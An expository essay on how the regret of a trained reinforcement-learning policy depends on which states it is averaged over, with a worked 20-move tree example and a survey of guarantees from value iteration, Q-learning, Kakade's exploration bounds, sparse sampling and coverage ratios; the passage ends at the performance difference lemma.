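# How close a trained policy is to maximising reward: regret on the training distribution and regret over all states

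## Regret and the states over which it is taken

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from numerical rewards. An algorithm runs the program in some environment (a board game, a simulated robot, a conversation), records the rewards that follow its actions, and adjusts it so that it earns more. People often say that the resulting system "approximately maximises reward". They usually make this precise by computing the system's regret, which is the reward that the best possible behaviour would earn minus the reward that the actual behaviour earns. If regret is zero, no other behaviour would earn more, and if it is small, it is fair to say that the system approximately maximises reward.

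How much reward a policy gives up, called its regret, depends on the state it is in. Summarising regret in a single number therefore requires choosing which states to count and how heavily to weight them. The same policy can get a perfect score under one choice and fail almost completely under another, because it can act optimally in some states and very badly in others.

### States, policies and values

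The standard vocabulary comes from the Markov decision process, a mathematical model of step-by-step choice. *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018) introduces it in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. At each step the environment is in some state, and the program, called the agent, picks an action. The environment then produces a reward, a single number, and moves to a next state. The probabilities of the reward and next state depend only on the current state and action, so the state has to include everything about the past that affects what happens next.

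One of the chapter's examples is a robot that collects empty drink cans. It has two states, battery high and battery low. It can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one, and when the battery is low it can also recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1, and if the battery runs out and the robot needs rescuing, the reward is −3. A policy gives, for each state, the action to take or the probability of each action. One policy for this robot is "search when the battery is high, recharge when it is low".

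The return is the total reward from some step onwards. Many tasks break into episodes that end, such as plays of a game, and each new episode starts from either a standard state or one drawn at random. In a task that never ends, the sum could grow without limit, so theorists multiply a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1.

The value $V^\pi(s)$ of a state $s$ under a policy $\pi$ is the expected return of an agent that starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent first takes action $a$ in $s$ and then follows $\pi$. The optimal value $V^*(s)$ is the highest value that any policy achieves in $s$, and $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking $a$ in $s$ and then acting optimally.

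Sutton and Barto rank one policy at least as high as another only if its value is at least as high in every state. An optimal policy ranks at least as high as all others, and a finite Markov decision process always has one. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, credit Bellman and Dreyfus (1959) with the theorem that a single policy maximises the return from every starting state. Xiao (2022), in *On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods*, points out that this solution does not depend on how likely each starting state is. Regret can therefore be measured against the same optimal value function $V^*$, whichever states it is taken over.

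When two policies are imperfect, each may do better than the other in some states, and then neither ranks above the other until we specify how much each state matters. Agarwal and colleagues do this with a distribution $\rho$ over starting states. They write the agent's goal as $\max_\pi V^\pi(\rho)$, the highest expected return when starting states follow $\rho$. Every policy that is optimal in Sutton and Barto's sense achieves this goal, but a policy can also achieve it and still be terrible in states it never enters.

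Which states a policy enters is the business of its visitation distribution, written $d^\pi$, which records how often the policy is in each state when it runs in a given environment. For episodes of fixed length $H$ it is the average over the steps,

$$d^\pi(s)=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\Pr(s_t=s),$$

and Agarwal and colleagues use a discounted version, in which later steps weigh less. The can-collecting robot shows how lopsided it can be. Waiting does not drain the battery, so a robot that starts with a high battery and waits whenever the battery is high stays in that state for good. Its visitation distribution puts all its weight on "high". Whatever the policy prescribes for a low battery, good or bad, no reward ever depends on it.

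### Regret after learning and regret during learning

Much of the theoretical literature uses "regret" for something that piles up while an algorithm is still learning. If the algorithm plays policy $\pi_t$ in episode $t$, its cumulative regret after $T$ episodes is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(V^*(\rho)-V^{\pi_t}(\rho)\bigr).$$

*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the simplest case, the multi-armed bandit, which has one state and several actions, or "arms". The goal is sublinear regret, meaning that total regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes $T$, so the average regret per episode shrinks towards zero.

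Cumulative regret can be large even when the final policy is optimal. Suppose one arm gives a reward of 1 and another gives 0, and an algorithm tries each 500 times before always choosing the better one. Its cumulative regret stays at 500, although its final policy has no regret. An algorithm can also have a tiny average regret and a useless final policy, if it performs well for a million episodes and then one bad update ruins the policy.

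Theorists have several names for the quantity that measures only the end result of learning. *Multi-Armed Sampling Problem and the End of Exploration* (2025) calls it simple regret, which in a bandit depends only on the last choice. Hardt and Recht's textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) compares cumulative regret with the error of a "probably approximately correct" learner, which spends all its time gathering data and only then produces a policy for assessment. In *Regret-Optimal Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs with Short Burn-In Time*, Ji and Li (2023) criticise such measures for assessing only the final policy and ignoring performance during learning. That limitation matters when every mistake during learning counts, but not when the question is whether a trained policy approximately maximises reward, since that question concerns only the final policy.

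(A reader of these papers will meet other quantities close by. Ji and Li discuss the "sample complexity of exploration", which counts how many steps fell short by more than a set margin but not by how much. Xiao turns rewards into costs to suit the conventions of optimisation, replacing each reward $r$ with $1-r$, and calls the result regret. Neither is the regret of a finished policy.)

### Four measures

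The building block is state regret, the best return achievable from a state minus the return the policy gets from it:

$$\Delta(s)=V^*(s)-V^\pi(s).$$

It is never negative, and it is zero in a state from which the policy cannot do better.

In this formula, $V^*$ refers to the best of all policies, but regret can also be measured against something weaker. The policy or set of policies it is measured against is called the comparator. Murphy's survey, also called *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), defines regret against the best policy in some chosen class. Agarwal and colleagues note that when a restricted family, such as neural networks of a given design, may not contain the optimum, the most one can hope for is to match the best member of the family. Hardt and Recht warn that the comparator may not be very good, in which case a small regret does not show that the policy is good. The four measures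 below use the best of all policies as the comparator.

Given any distribution $w$ over states, the average state regret is

$$R_w(\pi)=\sum_s w(s)\,\Delta(s),$$

and three of the measures differ only in what they put in place of $w$.

Start-state regret uses $\rho$, the distribution of states in which episodes begin. It equals $V^*(\rho)-V^\pi(\rho)$, the difference between the best expected return for a whole episode and the policy's expected return. This is what most authors mean by the regret of a finished policy. Murphy's survey defines regret this way, and Agarwal and colleagues call the same difference "suboptimality".

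Training-distribution regret weights each state by $\mu$, its frequency in the data from which the algorithm updated the policy. Those data normally come from a succession of policies, beginning with a poor one. If version $k$ supplied a share $c_k$ of the data, then $\mu=\sum_k c_k\,d^{\pi_k}$. The states come from the whole history of training, but the shortfall in each is that of the finished policy. Unlike cumulative regret, this measure therefore excludes mistakes that only earlier versions made.

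Own-visitation regret weights states by $d^\pi$, the visitation distribution of the finished policy. The weights depend on the policy under test, so a policy lowers its own-visitation regret by avoiding the states in which it is weak.

Worst-case regret, $\max_s\Delta(s)$, is the largest state regret over all states, however rarely the state where it occurs is visited. The "maximum regret" in Murphy's survey is a maximum over a set of possible environments rather than over the states of one environment.

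An optimal policy has zero regret on all four measures. For a suboptimal policy, the choice of measure determines whether a common argument, the large-state-space objection, holds. According to this objection, training reaches too few states for the resulting policy to be near-optimal, so the policy should not be called an approximate reward maximiser. One source is Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), in which he argues that an agent in the real world will never try every action, so theorems that guarantee convergence to an optimal policy do not apply to it.

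A state space can be too large for training to visit most of it. Ji and Li mention noughts and crosses on a 5-by-5 board, which has $3^{25}$ states, about 850 billion, although no game lasts more than 25 moves. Sutton and Barto put backgammon at about $10^{20}$ states. The remaining question is whether missing most of the states makes regret large.

### A tree with a million states

A simple example is a game of 20 moves, each a choice between left and right. Every sequence of moves leads to a different position, so the positions form a binary tree, with one at the start, two after the first move, four after the second, and $2^{19}=524{,}288$ before the last. The player therefore has a decision to make in $2^{20}-1=1{,}048{,}575$ states. In each state, one action gives a reward of 1/20 and the other gives 0, and which action is rewarded varies from state to state. Rewards are not discounted.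 A player who always chooses the rewarded action gets a total reward of exactly 1 and passes through 20 states, which we call the best path.

The depth $d$ of a state in the tree runs from 0 at the start to 19 at the last decision. A state at depth $d$ has $20-d$ decisions left, so $V^*(s)=(20-d)/20$.

Now consider a policy that chooses the paying action in the 20 states of the best path and the wrong action in all the other 1,048,555. It acts optimally in 20 states out of 1,048,575, or 0.0019% of them. On the path its state regret is 0. Off the path it never earns anything again, because no branch leads back, and so it forfeits everything still on offer:

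$$\Delta(s)=\frac{20-d}{20}\quad\text{for every state off the path.}$$

The one-step gap, $g(s)=V^*(s)-Q^*(s,\pi(s))$, is what the policy loses through its action in $s$ if every later action is optimal. It is 0.05 in every state off the path. State regret is up to 19 times as large because the policy makes the same sort of mistake at each later move.

Start-state regret is $\Delta$ at the root, which is 0 because the root is on the best path. From there the policy visits only the other states on that path, so its own-visitation regret is also 0.

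The worst case is the state reached by a wrong first move, because states higher in the tree have more reward left to lose. This state is at depth 1 with 19 decisions left, and the policy gets all of them wrong, so its regret there is $19/20=0.95$.

An even average over all states needs a count. Depth $d$ has $2^d$ states, of which one is on the path, so

$$\frac{1}{1{,}048{,}575}\sum_{d=1}^{19}(2^d-1)\,\frac{20-d}{20}=\frac{104{,}846}{1{,}048{,}575}\approx 0.10.$$

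Next, weight the states by how often a player who flips a coin at every move would visit them. Such a player spends one step at each depth and is still on the best path at depth $d$ with probability $2^{-d}$. The average regret of our policy over those states is

$$\frac{1}{20}\sum_{d=0}^{19}\bigl(1-2^{-d}\bigr)\frac{20-d}{20}\approx\frac{210-38}{400}=0.43.$$

The training-distribution regret follows from the last figure. If 10% of the training states came from random play early on and 90% from the final policy, it is $0.1\times0.43+0.9\times0=0.043$. It is proportional to the share of random play, so 1% would make it 0.0043 and 50% would make it 0.215.

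The coin-flipping player earns half of the available reward from every state, so its state regret is $(20-d)/40$ both on and off the path. The table compares this policy with the first, using the same training distribution for both.

| States that count | Right only on the best path | Coin-flipping |
|---|---|---|
| Start state | 0 | 0.50 |
| The policy's own visits | 0 | 0.26 |
| Training states (10% random play, 90% best path) | 0.043 | 0.26 |
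| All states, evenly | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| States of random play | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| Worst state | 0.95 | 0.50 |

The policy that knows the best path is better in the first three rows, and it earns the full 1 per episode where the coin-flipper earns a half. The coin-flipper, which has learned nothing, is better in the last three. Neither ranks above the other in Sutton and Barto's ordering, because each does better in some states, so any overall ranking depends on how the states are weighted.

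The even average is not really neutral, because it also weights states by a particular distribution, one that no way of playing from the start of this tree would produce. Half of all the states are at the last level, where only 0.05 is left to lose, and three quarters are in the last two levels. That is why a policy that is wrong in more than 99.99% of states has an average regret of only 0.10. Random play spends as much time near the root as near the leaves, and averaging over the states it visits gives the same policy more than four times that regret.

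Start-state regret and own-visitation regret can also differ, though both are 0 for the policy that knows the path. A mistake adds to the regret of every state visited up to and including the one where it is made, so the average over visits depends on when the mistake happens. If a policy makes one mistake per episode, at the first move, and otherwise plays perfectly, its start-state regret is 0.05, but the other 19 states it visits have no regret, and the average over its visits is $0.05/20=0.0025$. If the mistake comes at the last move instead, start-state regret is still 0.05, but every visited state now has a regret of 0.05, so the average is also 0.05.

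The large-state-space objection rests on the premise that training leaves most states unvisited, which is true in this tree. If training lasts a million episodes, 100,000 of them random, the random episodes reach at most 19% of the states at the last level, because each reaches only one. The episodes on the best path add one more state. The policy is therefore wrong almost everywhere in the tree, yet it is exactly optimal from the start state. The objection fails here if "approximate reward maximiser" refers to the return the policy actually earns, but succeeds about as completely as it could if the term refers to every state.

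In the tree, I assumed that the policy is always wrong in states it has no experience of, but it would more plausibly be right half the time. Replacing the wrong actions off the path with coin flips halves every non-zero figure in the first column, so the worst case becomes 0.475, but the pattern stays the same.

TD-Gammon, Tesauro's backgammon program, plays with exceptional skill, but Sutton and Barto conjecture that it may make bad decisions in a large fraction of the game's states, on boards that never come up against expert opponents. They consider it an advantage of reinforcement learning that it puts effort into the states an agent meets often at the expense of those it rarely meets.

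A policy that is right only on the best path does well as long as the agent keeps meeting the same states. Suppose that after training the environment starts to reverse one action in a hundred at random. A policy that is right everywhere loses only the reversed moves and still earns 0.99 per episode. The policy that is right only on the best path leaves it in about 18% of episodes and earns almost nothing afterwards, so its expected return drops to 0.90. Its start-state regret of 0 before the change did not predict this drop, and its worst-case regret of 0.95 would have greatly overstated it.

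## 1957 to 2003: guarantees that hold in every state

The early theory of sequential decisions gave guarantees for the worst state. It grew out of dynamic programming, which Bellman set out in 1957 and which computes the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it. Many later algorithms use the same idea. Xiao notes that proofs about them mostly rely on a property called contraction, at least when a table holds a separate entry for every state. Contraction concerns the largest error over all states, and an average error need not behave the same way. This is the main reason the early guarantees were for the worst state.

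### Value iteration

The simplest of these algorithms is value iteration. It starts with any guess $V_0$ at the optimal values and improves the guess in sweeps, each of which recomputes every state:

$$V_{k+1}(s)=\max_a\Bigl[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_k(s')\Bigr].$$

Here $r(s,a)$ is the expected reward for action $a$ in state $s$, and $P(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that the next state is $s'$. The optimal value function $V^*$ is the only one that a sweep leaves unchanged.

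Let $e_k=\max_s|V_k(s)-V^*(s)|$ be the largest error after $k$ sweeps. To see what one more sweep does to it, take any state and any action in it. The bracket computed from $V_k$ and the bracket computed from $V^*$ contain the same reward, so they differ only by $\gamma$ times an average of the errors in the possible next states. An average of errors cannot exceed the largest of them, so the difference is at most $\gamma e_k$. This holds for each action, and if no action's score moves by more than $\gamma e_k$, the best score cannot move by more than that either. Therefore

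$$e_{k+1}\le\gamma e_k,\qquad\text{and so}\qquad e_k\le\gamma^k e_0.$$

If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.9$, no return can exceed $1/(1-\gamma)=10$. A first guess of 0 everywhere is therefore wrong by at most 10, and 44 sweeps bring the error below 0.1 in every state.

The argument fails if we use the average error over all states, weighted equally, instead of the largest error. For example, a million states might all lead to the same state $z$, with a guess that is right everywhere except in $z$, where it is off by 1. The average error is then one millionth. After one sweep, the error in $z$ has spread to every state, where the guess is now off by $\gamma = 0.9$, so the average error has risen to 0.9. The largest error has fallen from 1 to 0.9, as the inequality guarantees.

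The bound $e_k\le\gamma^k e_0$ does not depend on the number of states, so 44 sweeps are enough for two states or for backgammon's $10^{20}$. But each sweep takes longer when there are more states. A computer that updated a billion states per second would need about 3,000 years for one sweep of backgammon.

### Acting on an approximate value function

In a large problem a program has to make do with an estimate $\hat V$ of the optimal values, perhaps one that a neural network computes. It can then act greedily, which means choosing in each state the action with the highest $r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\hat V(s')$. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, asked whether small errors in the estimate could make such a policy arbitrarily bad. They proved that they cannot. If $\hat V$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $V^*$ in every state,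 the greedy policy's state regret satisfies

$$\Delta(s)\le\frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}\quad\text{for every state }s.$$

Their proof starts from the state $z$ where the greedy policy has the most regret. According to the estimated values, the greedy action in $z$ is at least as good as the optimal one. The estimate overvalues the greedy action by at most $\gamma\varepsilon$ and undervalues the optimal one by at most $\gamma\varepsilon$, so the one-step gap $g(z)$ is at most $2\gamma\varepsilon$. State regret is the one-step gap plus the discounted average regret in the next states, and no next state has more regret than $z$. Therefore $\Delta(z)\le2\gamma\varepsilon+\gamma\Delta(z)$, and rearranging gives the bound.

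Bertsekas had published a bound in 1987 that lacked the factor $\gamma$ in the numerator. If action values are estimated instead, with error at most $\varepsilon$ for every state and action, Singh and Yee's bound is $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. The course notes *Upper bounds on policy loss* derive the same constant.

A two-state example comes close to the bound. A machine gives a reward of −0.17 for each step it is kept on. Switching it off gives a reward of 0, as does every step after that. Switching off at once is optimal, so both states have an optimal value of 0. If the estimated values are 0.1 for "on" and −0.1 for "off", and $\gamma=0.9$, keeping the machine on appears to be worth $-0.17+0.09=-0.08$, and switching it off $-0.09$. The greedy policy therefore keeps it on forever and loses $0.17/(1-0.9)=1.7$, while the bound is 1.8. Even a problem with very few states can have a large worst-case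 regret if the policy keeps repeating a small mistake in one of them.

The bound is much weaker when the estimate comes from imperfect sweeps of value iteration. If every sweep adds a new error of up to $\eta$, the largest error settles at no more than $\eta/(1-\gamma)$, and the greedy policy can lose up to $2\gamma\eta/(1-\gamma)^2$. With $\eta=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.9$, that is 1.8 out of a possible 10. With $\gamma=0.99$, the bound is 198, which guarantees nothing because the largest possible loss is 100.

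Singh and Yee caution that nobody can compute $\varepsilon$ in practice, because that would require knowing $V^*$. A program can instead measure $\delta$, the largest change that one more sweep would make to $\hat V$, and contraction implies that $\varepsilon\le\delta/(1-\gamma)$. They also caution that $\delta$, like $\varepsilon$, is a maximum over all states, so finding it exactly means checking them all.

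They also caution that a policy may lose little discounted reward and still fail the task completely. If the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal 20 steps away and $\gamma=0.5$, the best policy's return is about one millionth, so a policy that never reaches the goal has a regret of only about one millionth.

Kakade (2003), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*, identified the maximum error over states as the obstacle to guarantees that do not depend on the number of states. In supervised learning, where a program learns from labelled examples, the sample needed to estimate the average error depends on the desired accuracy and not on the number of possible inputs. The maximum error cannot be estimated this way, because a thousand randomly chosen states can show that the average error is small and still miss the one state in a billion where it is very large.

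### Q-learning and unlimited visits

Value iteration needs to know the rewards and transition probabilities. Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989, works from experience alone. It keeps a table with one entry $Q(s,a)$ for each state and action. Whenever the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives reward $r$ and arrives in $s'$, it changes that one entry:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\bigl(r+\gamma\max_b Q(s',b)\bigr).$$

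The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the entry moves towards the new evidence.

Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that every entry in the Q-learning table converges with probability 1 to its optimal value $Q^*(s,a)$. In his introduction to the same journal issue, Sutton called this the first complete proof. The theorem assumes a finite set of states and actions, bounded rewards and a discount factor below 1, though Watkins and Dayan sketch an extension to undiscounted tasks that are certain to end. Each learning rate must be at least 0 and below 1. For each state-action pair, the rates over successive visits must sum to infinity, while their squares must have a finite sum. A rate of $1/(n+1)$ on the $n$-th visit meets these conditions.

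Watkins and Dayan say the most important condition is that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. This follows from the requirement that the learning rates sum to infinity, since finitely many rates below 1 have a finite sum. They remark that when outcomes are random, no method could guarantee finding an optimal policy under a weaker condition. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 0.05, and another gives 100 once in a thousand tries on average and otherwise nothing. The second is worth twice as much on average, but there is a 37% chance that a thousand tries of it yield no reward. More tries make this less likely, but no finite number rules it out.

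In their proof, Watkins and Dayan imagine that the agent writes each step of its experience on a card and stacks the cards in order. The stack defines an artificial decision process. To take an action in a state, one searches down from the top for a card with that state and action, accepts it with a probability equal to the learning rate in use when the agent wrote it, and replays the recorded reward and next state. Watkins and Dayan show that the entries in the Q-table are exactly the optimal action values of this artificial process. As the stack grows, the artificial process becomes more like the real one, so its optimal values converge to the real ones. The resemblance has to hold for every state-action pair, so the agent must try every pair infinitely often.

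The theorem also depends on storing the values in a table. Each entry is updated separately, so experience in one state affects the estimates for actions in another only through the values of successor states. Watkins had already shown that Q-learning may fail to converge correctly when the values are stored in other ways, so the theorem does not cover a neural network, in which one update changes the estimates for many states.

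Turner is therefore right that this theorem cannot show that a real agent's policy is optimal. The theorem also does not show that the policy is far from optimal, because it gives no figure for the regret of an agent that stops early, either in the worst state or in the states the agent visits.

### Where the number of states enters

A simple construction shows how much data a guarantee for every state can require. Take $S$ separate states with $A$ actions each, and let an episode consist of one action in one state. In each state one action pays 1 with probability 0.55 and the others pay 1 with probability 0.50. Which action is better varies from state to state without any pattern. Telling a 55% coin from a fair one takes a number of flips of the order of $1/0.05^2=400$, and since no state contains a clue about another, the learner has to do this everywhere. The total is of the order of

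$$\frac{S\times A}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the difference between the two probabilities. With a million states and two actions it comes to roughly 800 million samples. A learner that samples only half of the states can do no better than guess in the rest.

An algorithm can also achieve this growth with the number of state-action pairs, up to other factors. *Reinforcement learning sample complexity analysis*, a list of results, credits Kearns and Singh with a bound of order $SA$ on the number of samples Q-learning needs when it can use a simulator to sample any state.

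The large-state-space objection has a sound argument behind it here. If the environment has no pattern and the comparator is the best of all policies, near-optimality in every state requires data from nearly every state. Both conditions are needed. The survey of open problems *An Incomplete Theory for RL* says the number of samples must grow in proportion to the number of states because the learner competes with all possible policies. There are $A^S$ deterministic policies, and the logarithm of that number, $S\log A$, is the usual measure of how much there is to learn. A learner that competes only with a smaller set of policies has less to learn, but the survey warns that for many such sets the number of samples needed can be exponential in the length of an episode.

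The construction also implies little about start-state regret unless episodes begin in many of the $S$ states. If every episode begins in the same state, the learner needs a few hundred samples of each action there and can ignore the other 999,999 states.

### Counting the steps that fall short

Kakade's thesis contains a guarantee that takes the states a learner visits into account. He considers an agent that has no simulator and cannot restart, so that its experience forms one unbroken chain. At each time step $t$ the agent is in some state $s_t$, and one can compare what the learning algorithm will earn from there with the best possible. The sample complexity of exploration is the number of time steps at which

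$$V^{\mathcal A_t}(s_t)<V^*(s_t)-\varepsilon,$$

where $\mathcal A_t$ is the algorithm as it stands at time $t$, including whatever it will learn later. *Directed Exploration in PAC Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2018) writes the definition out in this form. An algorithm meets a bound if, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the count stays below it whatever the starting state and however long the agent runs.

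Kakade stresses that the agent only has to act near-optimally from "those states it happens to visit", not from every state. This differs from a bound on the largest error, because a state that the agent never enters cannot add to the count, however badly the agent would behave there.

He proves such a bound for a modified version of R-max, an algorithm by Brafman and Tennenholtz. The agent treats a state as known once it has tried every action there $m$ times. It builds a model of the known states from its records and assumes that every unknown state gives the maximum reward forever. Then it follows the best plan for this optimistic model. If the plan will probably stay among known states, where the model is accurate, it is near-optimal in the real environment. So a plan that is not near-optimal must have a substantial chance of reaching an unknown state, where the agent tries the action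 it has tried least. That can happen at most $m\times S\times A$ times before every state is known, so the agent's plan can fail to be near-optimal at only a limited number of steps.

The number of states enters through that last product. Because $m$ grows with $S$ in Kakade's analysis, his upper bound on the count grows as $S^2A$, which is the number of transition probabilities in a full model of the environment. His lower bound is smaller, which suggests that an agent can act near-optimally without an accurate model. Lattimore and Hutter (2012), in *PAC Bounds for Discounted MDPs*, later proved upper and lower bounds on the count that agree up to logarithmic factors. For the upper bound, they assumed that each action leads to at most two possible next states, so a full model has only about $SA$ probabilities to learn.

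Once the agent has taken as many poor steps as the bound allows, its regret is at most $\varepsilon$ in every state it visits afterwards. But regret is always measured from the current state, so the count of poor steps understates the harm of irreversible mistakes. If a robot drives down a staircase and can never move again, no policy can earn any reward from there, so every later step counts as near-optimal.

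### A planner that is near-optimal in every state

The lower bounds apply to a learner that must produce a complete policy from limited data. Kearns, Mansour and Ng avoid them in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* (2002, first presented in 1999) by producing one decision at a time. Their algorithm stores no table and has no training phase. It needs a simulator, which they call a generative model, that takes any state and action and returns the reward and a randomly drawn next state. To choose an action in state $s$, the algorithm does the following.

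1. It calls the simulator $C$ times for each of the $k$ actions in $s$, which produces $kC$ next states.
2. It does the same from each of those states, and so on to a depth of $H$ steps.
3. It gives the states at the bottom of the resulting tree a value of 0 and works back up. At each state it scores every action by its reward plus $\gamma$ times the average value of its $C$ sampled successors, and keeps the highest score.
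4. It takes the action that scores highest in $s$. In the next state it begins again.

With two actions, $C=3$ and $H=3$, the tree takes $6+36+216=258$ calls.

Neither $C$ nor $H$ depends on the number of states. The tree can stop at depth $H$ because discounting makes everything beyond it worth at most $\gamma^H$ times the largest possible return. If an action can lead to a billion different states, $C$ samples are far too few to estimate how likely each state is, but they are enough to estimate the states' average value well, which is all the algorithm needs. Similarly, an opinion poll of a thousand people is about as accurate in a large country as in a small one. Errors do not build up from the bottom of the tree to the top, because each level multiplies the error from the level below by $\gamma$, as a sweep of value iteration does.

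Kearns and colleagues prove that with suitable $C$ and $H$ the resulting policy has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in every state, even if there are infinitely many. A policy can therefore be near-optimal everywhere in a state space too large to visit. In the tree of 20 moves from the previous section, a planner can find out which of the two moves is rewarded by calling a simulator twice, so looking one step ahead is enough for it to act optimally in all 1,048,575 states without having visited any of them beforehand.

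Each decision takes on the order of $(kC)^H$ calls. For two actions, rewards of at most 1, $\gamma=0.9$ and a permitted regret of 1 out of a possible 10, the theorem prescribes $H=79$ and $C\approx5.5\times10^{10}$, which gives about $10^{872}$ calls. Going through all $10^{20}$ states of backgammon would take far less computation. Kearns and colleagues describe some ways to reduce the running time, such as sampling less at deeper levels, which reduces it to its square root, still about $10^{436}$.

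Some exponential growth in computation is unavoidable without further assumptions. Kearns and colleagues prove this with a binary tree of depth $H$ in which one randomly chosen leaf carries the only reward. Nothing on the way down indicates where the reward is, so any planner must search on the order of $2^H$ leaves to be near-optimal from the root. The 20-move tree is easy only because it gives a reward at every move. Kearns and colleagues left open the problem of closing the gap between this lower bound and the computation their own algorithm needs.

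The algorithm needs the simulator because it has to try every action many times from the same state, and then from states the agent has never been in. An agent that learns only by acting cannot do this, because it may be unable to return to a state after leaving it. Kearns and colleagues note that their simulator provides less information than a complete table of probabilities but more than a single irreversible run of experience. It removes the problem of exploration. A policy that acts without a simulator must rely on what it retained from training, so its regret in a state it never met depends on how well that knowledge generalises.

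## Since 2002: guarantees weighted by a distribution of states

Early guarantees limited the largest error over all states. In *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, Kakade and Langford (2002) proved guarantees in which every error is an average over some distribution of states, which a learner can estimate from samples. These guarantees can still depend on the number of states, through the difference between the distribution that supplies the samples and the one that matters.

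### How one-step gaps add up

Take episodes of fixed length $H$ without discounting, and let the state include the number of the current step. To split the regret in a state into a part due to the action taken there and a part due to later actions, subtract $Q^*(s,\pi(s))$ and add it back:

$$\Delta(s)=\bigl[V^*(s)-Q^*(s,\pi(s))\bigr]+\bigl[Q^*(s,\pi(s))-V^\pi(s)\bigr].$$

The first bracket is the one-step gap $g(s)$. In the second, both terms begin with the same action, so they contain the same expected reward and lead to the same next states with the same probabilities. They differ only in how play continues, and that difference is the expected state regret in the next state. If the policy passes through states $s_0,s_1,\dots,s_{H-1}$, then on average $\Delta(s_k)$ equals $g(s_k)$ plus $\Delta(s_{k+1})$, and after the last step there is nothing left to lose. Applying this repeatedly from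 the start gives

$$R_\rho(\pi)=\sum_{k=0}^{H-1}\mathbb E\bigl[g(s_k)\bigr].$$

Start-state regret is therefore the sum of the expected one-step gaps along the policy's own path. The number of states does not appear in this sum, and wrong actions in states the policy never reaches add nothing to it.

Own-visitation regret averages $\Delta(s_0),\dots,\Delta(s_{H-1})$. A gap at step $k$ is part of the regret of every state up to and including $s_k$, which makes $k+1$ states, so

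$$R_{d^\pi}(\pi)=\frac1H\sum_{k=0}^{H-1}(k+1)\,\mathbb E\bigl[g(s_k)\bigr].$$

The factor $(k+1)/H$ is $1/H$ at the first step and 1 at the last. Therefore

$$\frac{R_\rho(\pi)}{H}\;\le\;R_{d^\pi}(\pi)\;\le\;R_\rho(\pi).$$

In the 20-move tree, the policy whose only mistake was at the first move and the policy whose only mistake was at the last are at the two ends of this range. The length of the episode limits how far the two measures can differ, and the size of the state space has no effect.

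If the visitation distribution is discounted too, one half of this result changes, because the factor becomes $(k+1)(1-\gamma)$, which exceeds 1 for late mistakes. With $\gamma=0.9$, a mistake at the twentieth step counts twice as much in own-visitation regret as in start-state regret.

### Coverage ratios

Regret under one distribution limits regret under another if the first gives enough weight to every state that the second includes. For two distributions $w$ and $u$, the coverage ratio is the largest factor by which $w$ exceeds $u$:

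$$C(w,u)=\max_s\frac{w(s)}{u(s)}.$$

State regret is never negative, so

$$R_w(\pi)=\sum_s\frac{w(s)}{u(s)}\,u(s)\,\Delta(s)\;\le\;C(w,u)\,R_u(\pi).$$

If $u$ misses a state that $w$ includes, the ratio is infinite and there is no bound. Xiao notes that the ratio is not symmetric. In the 20-move tree, random play reaches the last state of the best path once in $2^{19}$ episodes, so the ratio of the best path to random play is 524,288. The ratio in the other direction is infinite, because a player who follows the best path never reaches most of the states that random play reaches.

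Two ratios involving the training distribution $\mu$ are small however many states there are. If the finished policy supplied a share $c$ of the training data, then $\mu$ is at least $c\,d^\pi$ in every state, so own-visitation regret is at most $R_\mu(\pi)/c$. If every earlier version of the policy drew its start states from the same distribution $\rho$, then each spent one of every $H$ steps in a start state, so $\mu$ is at least $\rho/H$ and start-state regret is at most $H\,R_\mu(\pi)$.

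The policy that was right only on the best path had a training-distribution regret of 0.043 when its final form generated 90% of the data. The two bounds are then 0.048 and 0.86, although both true values are 0. The second bound is loose, but it implies that a policy with small enough training-distribution regret is near-optimal from the start state, even if training missed almost all states. It is still difficult to find out whether that regret is small, because it is measured against $V^*$, which the learner does not know.

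Worst-case regret is at least as large as any average. To bound it from above, let $w$ put all its weight on the worst state and let $u$ be even over $N$ states. The coverage ratio is then $1/(1/N)=N$, so

$$\max_s\Delta(s)\;\le\;N\times\text{(average regret over all states)}.$$

The two sides are equal when all the regret is in one state. A policy that has a regret of 1 in one state out of a million and 0 in the others has an average regret of one millionth. A guarantee for every state therefore depends again on the number of states. For backgammon's $10^{20}$ states, the average regret would have to be below $10^{-21}$ to guarantee that no state has a regret above 0.1.

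### The performance difference lemma

The central tool of Kakade and Langford compares any two policies. It uses the advantage of an action,

$$A^\pi(s,a)=Q^\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(s),$$

which is what a policy $\pi$ would gain by taking action $a$ once in state $s$ and then continuing as usual. For episodes of length $H$, the performance difference lemma states that

$$V^{\pi'}(\rho)-V^\pi(\rho)=\sum_{k=0}^{H-1}\mathbb E_{\pi'}\bigl[A^\pi(s_k,a_k)\bigr],$$

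where $\pi'$ plays the episode and $\pi$ supplies the advantages.

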